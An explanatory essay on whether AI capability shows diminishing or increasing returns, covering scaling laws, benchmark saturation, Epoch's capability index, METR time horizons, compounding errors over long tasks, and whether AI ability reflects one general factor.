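# Does AI capability bring diminishing or increasing returns as it broadens?

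## What does it mean to ask whether AI capability has diminishing or increasing returns?

An activity has diminishing returns when each further equal input adds less to the result than the one before, and increasing returns when it adds more. Fertiliser on a single field has diminishing returns because the tenth sack adds less to the harvest than the second. A telephone network has increasing returns because each new subscriber gives all the others one more person to call. Researchers, investors and forecasters now apply both terms to artificial intelligence. Capability here means what an AI system can do, as distinct from what people use it for or what follows from its use. AI systems have become more capable on almost every test people have devised for them, but people who agree about the test results disagree about whether each further gain changes the world less or more than the last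 one.

One view is that progress on any single measure matters less over time. Once software translates a contract well enough for the parties to sign, a slightly better translation changes little. Another view is that abilities can accomplish more together than separately. A system that can write code, run it, read the error message and look up the fix can finish a job that it couldn't finish with any one of those skills alone. On this view, the important measure is breadth, meaning the range of abilities in which a system is good enough for people to rely on it.

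Both views can hold for the same AI system at the same time. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots helps little when there are no spare planes. Economists call planes and pilots complements because having more of one raises the value of the other. Two things are substitutes if having more of one lowers the value of the other, as when a new coach service runs on the same route as a railway. An air force that adds only pilots runs into diminishing returns, but it may avoid them by adding planes as well. Similarly, improving a single AI ability can bring diminishing returns even while adding more abilities brings increasing returns.

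### Resources, scores and consequences

"Returns" in AI can refer to any of three relationships: how capability changes with the resources developers spend, how test scores change with capability, and how the consequences of using AI change with its capability. Each relationship has its own curve, and a bend in one curve is not evidence of a bend in another.

As a rough rule, AI capability grows with the logarithm of resources. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's "intelligence" roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly data and computing power (compute). Under a logarithm, multiplying resources by the same factor always raises capability by the same amount. If a tenfold increase in compute produces one step of improvement, a second step takes a hundred times the original compute, and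 a third takes a thousand times.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates how much more compute each improvement requires. OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. The logarithm is an approximation, though. In OpenAI's 2020 study of test loss, which measures how inaccurate a model's predictions are, compute had to grow a millionfold to halve the loss from 6 to 3. If accuracy *a* is the reciprocal of the loss, the compute required is *C* = *k*·*a*²⁰, where *k* is a constant, so doubling the accuracy multiplies the compute by 2²⁰, or about a million. A twentieth power grows more slowly than an exponential, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

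Progress over time has nevertheless looked steady, because developers multiply their resources every year. Forethought cites estimates that compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed to about a third, so "effective" compute grew about twelvefold. At that rate, the logarithm of effective compute rises by the same amount each year. The same models therefore show diminishing returns when plotted against compute and a straight line when plotted against time. The essayist Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that when people speak of diminishing returns in scaling, they really mean a result worse than the known power laws predict. A headline about diminishing returns can thus mean either that results followed a power law or that they fell short of it.

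Researchers measure AI capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. Scores usually lie between 0 and 100% and tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Weak models get almost nothing right, strong models get almost everything right, and the score responds much to ability only in between. Scores on different benchmarks are not directly comparable, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses results from many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The values mean nothing in isolation, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes that the estimate uses no information about time or compute, so if the index rises regularly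 with compute, that is a finding rather than a product of the method.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on Epoch's capability index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The same gain in capability raises the ARC-AGI score by more than twice as many points. A benchmark's scores may therefore flatten only because of how that benchmark converts capability into scores.

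METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed a different sort of measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the time a skilled human needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours. The measure does not include how long the model itself takes.

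Most of the disagreement is about how capability relates to its consequences. In *Three Observations*, Altman claims that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". This means that each equal step in intelligence multiplies the value by a larger factor than the step before, whereas in exponential growth the factor stays the same. He infers that there is no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. That conclusion depends heavily on his claim about value, because if each step of intelligence cost ten times as much as the last and brought only the same benefit, investors would soon put their money elsewhere.

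Altman's claims about resources and value combine into one formula. If intelligence *I* equals *a*·ln *R*, where *R* is resources, and each unit of *I* multiplies value *V* by a constant factor, so that *V* = e^(*bI*), then *V* = *R*^(*ab*). The exponent *ab* is an elasticity, the percentage change in an outcome caused by a one per cent change in an input. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling resources raises value by about 41%, which is a diminishing return. With an elasticity of 2, doubling resources quadruples value, which is an increasing return. Value that grows exponentially with intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee increasing returns to spending. Under Altman's stronger claim, the elasticity rises with intelligence, so spending that has diminishing returns today could have increasing returns later.

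Altman's claim still needs testing, because he offers no data for it, gives no unit for intelligence or value, and runs a company that needs the investment. Forethought says only that it is entirely possible that financial returns grow fast enough to make up for the poor scaling, and adds that returns better than proportional would explain why a few firms each invest as much as they can. Amodei expects slow experiments, scarce data, and slow-changing laws and habits to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less over time as intelligence makes it possible to get round them. If he is right, the returns over one year could look quite different from the returns over ten.

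### Strategic relevance and its stand-ins

Strategic relevance is how much a capability changes what firms, states or AI systems can achieve. It is a narrower concept than "value", which is too vague to test. Nobody can observe strategic relevance directly, but economic output, the pace of research and advantage over rivals can serve as observable proxies.

Economic output has a natural unit, money. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, calls money the least bad measure because what customers will pay for a better model at least shows how much they value the improvement. Even so, economic indicators diverge. The essay notes that AI companies' revenue and capital spending have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect.

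For research, the obvious measure is speed-up, or how many times faster work goes with AI than without it. Estimates for coding alone vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates 2x. Its evidence includes a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x, a range METR itself considers too low, and an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 with a geometric mean of 4x.

Advantage over rivals depends on their abilities as well as one's own. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that the threshold to watch is an AI agent that beats the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills it lists for this are predicting people, persuading them and building coalitions, and planning over years. Many other skills hardly matter, since an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's cube can pay a person who can. A commenter on the essay objects that the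 humans would have AI tools too, so the threshold would rise as the agent improved.

These stand-ins don't always rise together. If every bank adopts the same AI for its paperwork, output rises but no bank gains an advantage over the others. If one state's AI finds a flaw in the software of an enemy's air defences, the state may gain a great advantage while economic output stays the same. Faster research may take years to affect either output or advantage. The same gain in ability can also raise one stand-in much more than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* observes that the best footballers are only slightly better than typical professionals in anything a stopwatch or tape can measure, yet their earnings and championships can be greater by orders of magnitude. This may be because the winners of a contest take almost all the rewards. A small edge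 in AI capability might likewise be worth a great deal in a race but little where customers pay for the amount of work done.

### Why the answer depends on units

Suppose one upgrade raises a system's success rate on a task from 50% to 90%, and another raises it from 90% to 99%. In the table below, log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last row assumes that failures are independent.

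| What one counts | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% | Upgrade to 90% | Upgrade to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per 100 tasks | 50 | 90 | 99 | 40 more | 9 more |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 50 | 10 | 1 | cut fivefold | cut tenfold |
| Log-odds of success | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | up 2.2 | up 2.4 |
| Average number of tasks up to the first failure | 2 | 10 | 100 | 8 more | 90 more |

The upgrade to 99% looks small in percentage points, but it is slightly the larger of the two in log-odds, and far larger for someone who wants to leave the system alone until it makes a mistake. Every row describes the same system using a different measure. A claim that returns are diminishing therefore has no clear meaning until the speaker specifies what both axes measure.

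The best-known charts of AI progress have the same problem. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months, so the same progress looks linear on the ECI chart and exponential on the time horizon chart. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the time horizon to put it on a roughly linear scale.

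Measuring progress in raw minutes gives odd results. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719 minutes. In minutes, that single upgrade is larger than all progress from the dawn of computing to Opus 4.5, but in doublings it is about 1.3. The essay also criticizes the ECI. Epoch intends a ten-point rise to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the spacing of the points comes from the shape of the curve that the method assumes between ability and score. We can tell from the data with some confidence which of two models is better, but much less about the size of the difference.

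That is a serious problem because stretching a scale can reverse the answer. Suppose value is the square of capability, *V* = *c*², so returns are increasing. Measuring the same ability as *k* = *c*³ ranks every model in the same order and fits the same observations equally well, but now *V* = *k*^(2/3), so returns are diminishing.

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that the logarithm of compute is the most natural scale, because success rates on tests plotted against it rise along symmetrical S-curves of similar width, while the same curves plotted against compute itself are lopsided. A commenter replies that test-makers choose the difficulty so that scores don't reach the maximum too soon, and that the curves would look much the same however fast AI improved. This is a serious objection, at least as long as the people who build the tests also watch the models.

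Elasticities do not solve this problem for an index like the ECI. Percentages are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which the ECI lacks. Its first version scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and the current one scores it at 150, so "one per cent more capable than GPT-5" has no fixed meaning. Dollars and hours of work do have a true zero, so we can combine Altman's claims about resources and value and check them by comparing money spent with money earned, without measuring intelligence. A claim about the returns to capability itself still requires choosing a measure of capability and defending it.

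## Do further gains on a single benchmark matter less?

Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so gains near full marks look small, but the ability behind them may still matter. That depends largely on how many steps in a row a job requires. A 1% error rate is good for a model that answers single questions, but at that rate a model has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake.

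### Why scores flatten near the ceiling

Epoch AI relates a model's benchmark score to its capability with the formula score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)). *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a narrower range of capability.

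When the score is *s*, it rises with capability at a rate of *α*·*s*(1 − *s*), so the same small gain in capability moves the score about five times less at 95% than at 50%, and about 25 times less at 99%. A few lucky answers can hide differences that small. On a test with equally hard questions, it takes about 25 times as many questions to measure the capability of a model that scores 99% as precisely as that of one that scores 50%. The same problem arises near zero.

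Epoch AI's data on three mathematics tests show the effect. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, and FrontierMath contains problems that professional mathematicians wrote to be very hard.

| Model | Date | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
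| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 129.0 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

Between GPT-4o and o3-mini, the ECI rose by 11.5 points and the olympiad score by 71 percentage points. Between o3-mini and GPT-5, the ECI rose by another 9 points, but the olympiad score rose by only 14. Anyone who watched that test alone would have concluded in August 2025 that progress had slowed sharply. On FrontierMath, the second gain was larger than the first. (The ECI is not an independent witness here, because Epoch AI estimates it partly from these scores.)

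A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates models. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Scores on the olympiad test rose from 6% to 91% in one year. GSM8K was nearly saturated by the time GPT-4 came out, while GPT-4 could solve almost none of the olympiad problems.

### A worn-out test or a finished ability?

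A saturated benchmark can hide differences between models that matter in practice. Suppose one model processes 98% of invoices correctly and another 99.8%. On a test of 100 invoices, their scores would probably be within a few points of each other. But a company with 100,000 invoices a month would have to find and correct 2,000 errors with the first model and 200 with the second. That difference might determine whether it still needs a department to check invoices.

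Further gains in an ability stop mattering only when they would change nothing for the people who use it. Spell-checking may be close to that point, since it can't improve once it catches every misspelling. But the evidence for this has to come from users, because the benchmark score looks the same whether further improvement would be useless or the test has no questions left that the AI gets wrong.

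Faulty questions can lower the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong on four questions out of a hundred, a model that answers everything correctly scores 96. A model that scores 99 was very likely exposed to the key, so a higher score near the top of a flawed test can indicate contamination rather than greater ability.

Developers can also raise a score by training for the test. Epoch AI lists this among the weaknesses of its index, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more aggressively than others. METR's time horizons have the same weakness. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the time horizons of the best models of 2025 fell between one and four hours, but METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length, and METR had published the topic of each one. A company that trained heavily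 on those topics could lengthen its model's measured horizon, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replies that six years of models and similar trends in other datasets support the upward trend. That is a good reason to trust the trend, but little reason to trust the figure for any particular model.

METR (2026) checked how much its results depend on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of its suite. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems that reward making code faster or more accurate. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0 to 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects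 that Opus 4.6 is just very good at this type of problem. Even if METR is right, strength in one kind of work added hours to a number that many readers take as a measure of general progress.

### How small gains compound over long tasks

The case against diminishing returns starts with how errors compound over many steps. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% chance of success, *n* is about 0.69/(1 − *p*) when *p* is close to 1, so the length of task a model can finish is inversely proportional to its error rate.

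| Step accuracy | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times longer, even though nobody would notice a gain of less than one percentage point on most benchmarks. At 99% accuracy, the elasticity of task length with respect to accuracy is about 100.

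*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that tests made of short questions give a false impression of slowing progress. The paper also calculates that for task length to double every period, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each gain is smaller than the last, so accuracy levels off while task length grows exponentially.

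The argument leaves out how much compute accuracy takes. If halving the error rate takes ten times the compute, so does doubling the length of task a model can finish. Length then grows only as the 0.3 power of compute, which is a strongly diminishing return. Because errors compound, scores can look flat while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly. Whether the spending pays off depends on how much more a customer will pay for a long task than for a short one.

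Errors also compound only where the steps depend on one another. METR, for instance, does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If someone can check each answer and redo the wrong ones, a 1% error rate adds about 1% more work, plus the checking. Within a task, a model can reduce compounding by noticing and fixing its own mistakes. A model with 99% step accuracy that catches and repairs nine out of ten errors gets about as far as one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none.

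To test whether real models follow the formula, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge and no planning. They gave the model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Their first experiment used one word per turn and tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

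Larger models lasted much longer on the task, even though the smaller ones already had all the knowledge it needed. The benefit of size did not seem to shrink, but the researchers had at most four sizes per family, so they did not try to fit a law to it.

The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy dropped as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's past answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and making the models larger did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training language models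 largely to continue a text in the likeliest way, since the likeliest continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The last experiment measured the largest number of words that a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six. Putting these lengths back into the formula gives an accuracy per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a test of a hundred single additions, both would usually have scored 99 or 100, although GPT-5 could finish a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

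This is strong evidence that a saturated test can hide a large difference, but weaker evidence about office work. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where a model has many possible actions and often several correct plans. Their scoring gives no credit when a model later corrects a mistake. A model could also write a one-line program to add 2,000 numbers, so nobody needs it to do the addition itself.

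### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's software tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself with tools, has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% time horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

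The model has only one number to estimate per agent, so an agent's 50% horizon determines its horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord combined these ratios with METR's original finding that horizons double every seven months, and calculated that agents would reach 80% reliability on a task about a year after reaching 50%, and 99% about four years after reaching 50%. Halving the failure rate doubles all these horizons, so under this model progress is proportionally the same at every level of reliability.

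The prediction in 3.1 is easy to test against METR's figures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord considered the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, close enough to his estimate given the noise. But on METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 later had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, compared with the 93 minutes that the half-life model predicts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists newer values from METR's data file as of October 2026.

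| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | – | – | – | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | current | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | current | 5.9 h | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | current | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 |

The size of an upgrade depends on how often a user needs the model to succeed. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, but the 80% horizon by only 1.4. These estimates are very uncertain, though. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% success and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%.

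Part of the gap comes from how METR calculates the numbers. It fits one S-shaped curve to each model's results and reads both horizons from that curve, so the 80% horizon depends heavily on the curve's slope. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty that made all the slopes slightly too shallow, which lowered the 80% horizons in general and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR enlarged its task suite and later removed the penalty. Together, these changes lowered the ratio of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon from nearly 11 to 6.

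Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, so a few such failures make the best-fitting curve much shallower. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Errors in the human times blur the curve further. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When no usable human time exists, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four.

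Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 26 models, a model's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas a curve based on human time alone would predict about 60%. A "50% horizon" therefore partly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only partly luck.

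A mixture of tasks can produce the wide gap even if Ord's model holds for every single task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its success rate falls to 80% at about 7 minutes and to 50% at about 51 minutes. The second time is about 7 times the first, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

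A different explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026), a blog post on METR's data, replaced Ord's constant failure rate with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, *κ*. The failure rate is constant if *κ* is 1, falls over time if *κ* is lower and rises if it is higher. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. With a *κ* of 0.6, the 50% horizon should be 6.6 times the 80% horizon, not far from the current ratios for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The result persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He remained puzzled that Opus 4.5, with its unusually wide gap between the two horizons, had much the same *κ* as other models.

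Ord may have conceded too much. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether failure rates fall within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the two successes are harder than the single longer one, and if it rises they are easier. In METR's current data, the median model's two successes were about as hard as one success at a task 1.6 times as long, which points towards a rising rate. None of the estimates in Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate.

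Zhao's work is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and its conclusions depend on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the current suite, the result also depends on whether one uses measured or estimated human times. A rising rate would fit the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, but it could equally mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Researchers would have to cut the same task to several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

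Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the existing results about equally well, with each doing better on seven models. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Much paid work needs at least 99% reliability, so we know less about the returns that matter most to employers than about returns at lower reliability.

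### How fast horizons grow, and where the measure runs out

METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new suite, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one. If that pace held and Ord's constant failure rate were right, agents would go from 50% to 99% reliability on a given task in a little over two years instead of four.

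These figures describe software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. METR (2026) acknowledges that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen. On some sets of tasks, length hardly predicts failure. For example, OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. This weakens the suggestion by Sinha and colleagues that the length of task a model can finish indicates its economic value.

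METR's suite was meant to outlast earlier tests, but it too is becoming too easy for the newest models. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. Metavert found no later update when it checked in October. A newer paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, measures a different quantity, the length of task a model can do without writing out any reasoning. It puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They also warn that the new estimate is rough because Astra has nearly saturated their tasks.

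Even in the range the suite can still measure, equal multiples of the time horizon do not represent equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI and compared this with how long it takes a human. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart. When they plotted their estimates of the models' underlying ability instead, the points nearly matched METR's original trend, so the flat stretch does not overturn the general picture of rapid progress, but it does make extrapolation riskier. Difficulty could rise unusually slowly or unusually quickly for tasks beyond the current 30-hour maximum, so a tenfold increase from 16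 hours to 160 might be a small improvement or an enormous one.

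## Is AI ability one thing or many?

If a single underlying ability drove every benchmark score, a model could not improve at one thing while staying the same at others, so it could not gain depth without breadth. A better score in mathematics would be a sign of better coding and translation too, and any claim about the returns to one ability would apply to all of them. If abilities are separate, developers can choose between depth and breadth, and it makes sense to ask which brings greater returns.

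*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extremes as statistical models. At one extreme, each benchmark measures its own ability, and an AI model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on another. At the other, an AI model's score on test *j* is *z*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g* + *ε*ⱼ, where *g* is its general ability, *λ*ⱼ is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on *g*), and *ε*ⱼ is the part of the score specific to that test. With scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 correlate at 0.81, so an AI model one standard deviation above average on one should be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on the other.

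Psychologists use *g*, or the general factor, to mean one underlying quantity that accounts for much of the agreement between scores on different tests. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904 after noticing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest.

### How Epoch AI puts many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the assumption that each model has a single level of ability. Epoch AI compares the index to chess ratings, which can place players and puzzles on one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams.

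Epoch AI compares models through the tests they have in common. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. If both scored 60% on test 2, they are probably about equally able. If A also scored 90% on test 1 and B scored 20% on test 3, then test 3 must be much harder than test 1. Epoch AI can then place a model that took only test 3 on the same scale as A. In practice, it estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so new results can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI's overview counts 41 benchmarks in the index, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported seven more in July. A model needs at least four scores to get a rating.

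Epoch AI calculated the trend of 14 points a year by fitting a straight line through 13 models, each of which had the highest score when it came out. They run from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, at 136.6, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at 162.5. All are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The same method gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which equals more than five months of progress at the trend rate.

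A single index rises whether models improve evenly or only in the fields that its benchmarks cover best. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. The index is therefore a good summary only if the benchmarks rank models in mostly the same order.

### How closely the benchmarks agree

Different benchmarks rank AI models in fairly similar orders. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, where 1 means two benchmarks put the same models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Some of these correlations rest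 on very little data, because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair.

Factor analysis and the related method of principal component analysis look for the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found a first component that accounted for 90%. He notes that the figure for human test scores is typically 40 to 60%.

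We can't yet conclude that AI ability is more unified than human ability. Five well-known question-and-answer tests may require similar abilities, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own result as a limitation of current benchmarks. In Epoch AI's larger and more varied collection, the first component explains only about half of the variance (Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*). Even that share may be too high, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes benchmarks look more alike than they are. Some researchers have found three factors and others eight. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changes in the models studied and to benchmark sets too narrow to represent all cognitive tasks.

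### Do tests of paid work measure something different?

For the returns to capability, the most useful comparison is between academic tests and tests that resemble paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison using data that the company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (one model can appear at several settings of reasoning effort). Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning that they resemble paid work. In GDPval, judges compare AI work on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work on a computer's command line, τ³-Banking tests banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests tool use in conversations with a simulated customer. The other eight cover subjects such as graduate-level science and following instructions. The main results are based on only the 96 configurations that had scores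 on all twelve.

Zhu first tested whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor. A common rule keeps a component only if it accounts for more variance than the matching component in random data of the same size. The first component accounted for as much variance as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, far above the threshold of 1.8. The second accounted for 0.9, below its threshold of 1.6. One factor was enough both before and after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date. Under the rule he had chosen in advance, the economic benchmarks therefore do not measure a separate ability.

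When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but so did Terminal-Bench Hard, which he had classed as scientific coding, and a test of general knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The three factors were also strongly correlated. If there is a distinct ability here, it seems closer to carrying out long tasks reliably than to anything specific to paid work.

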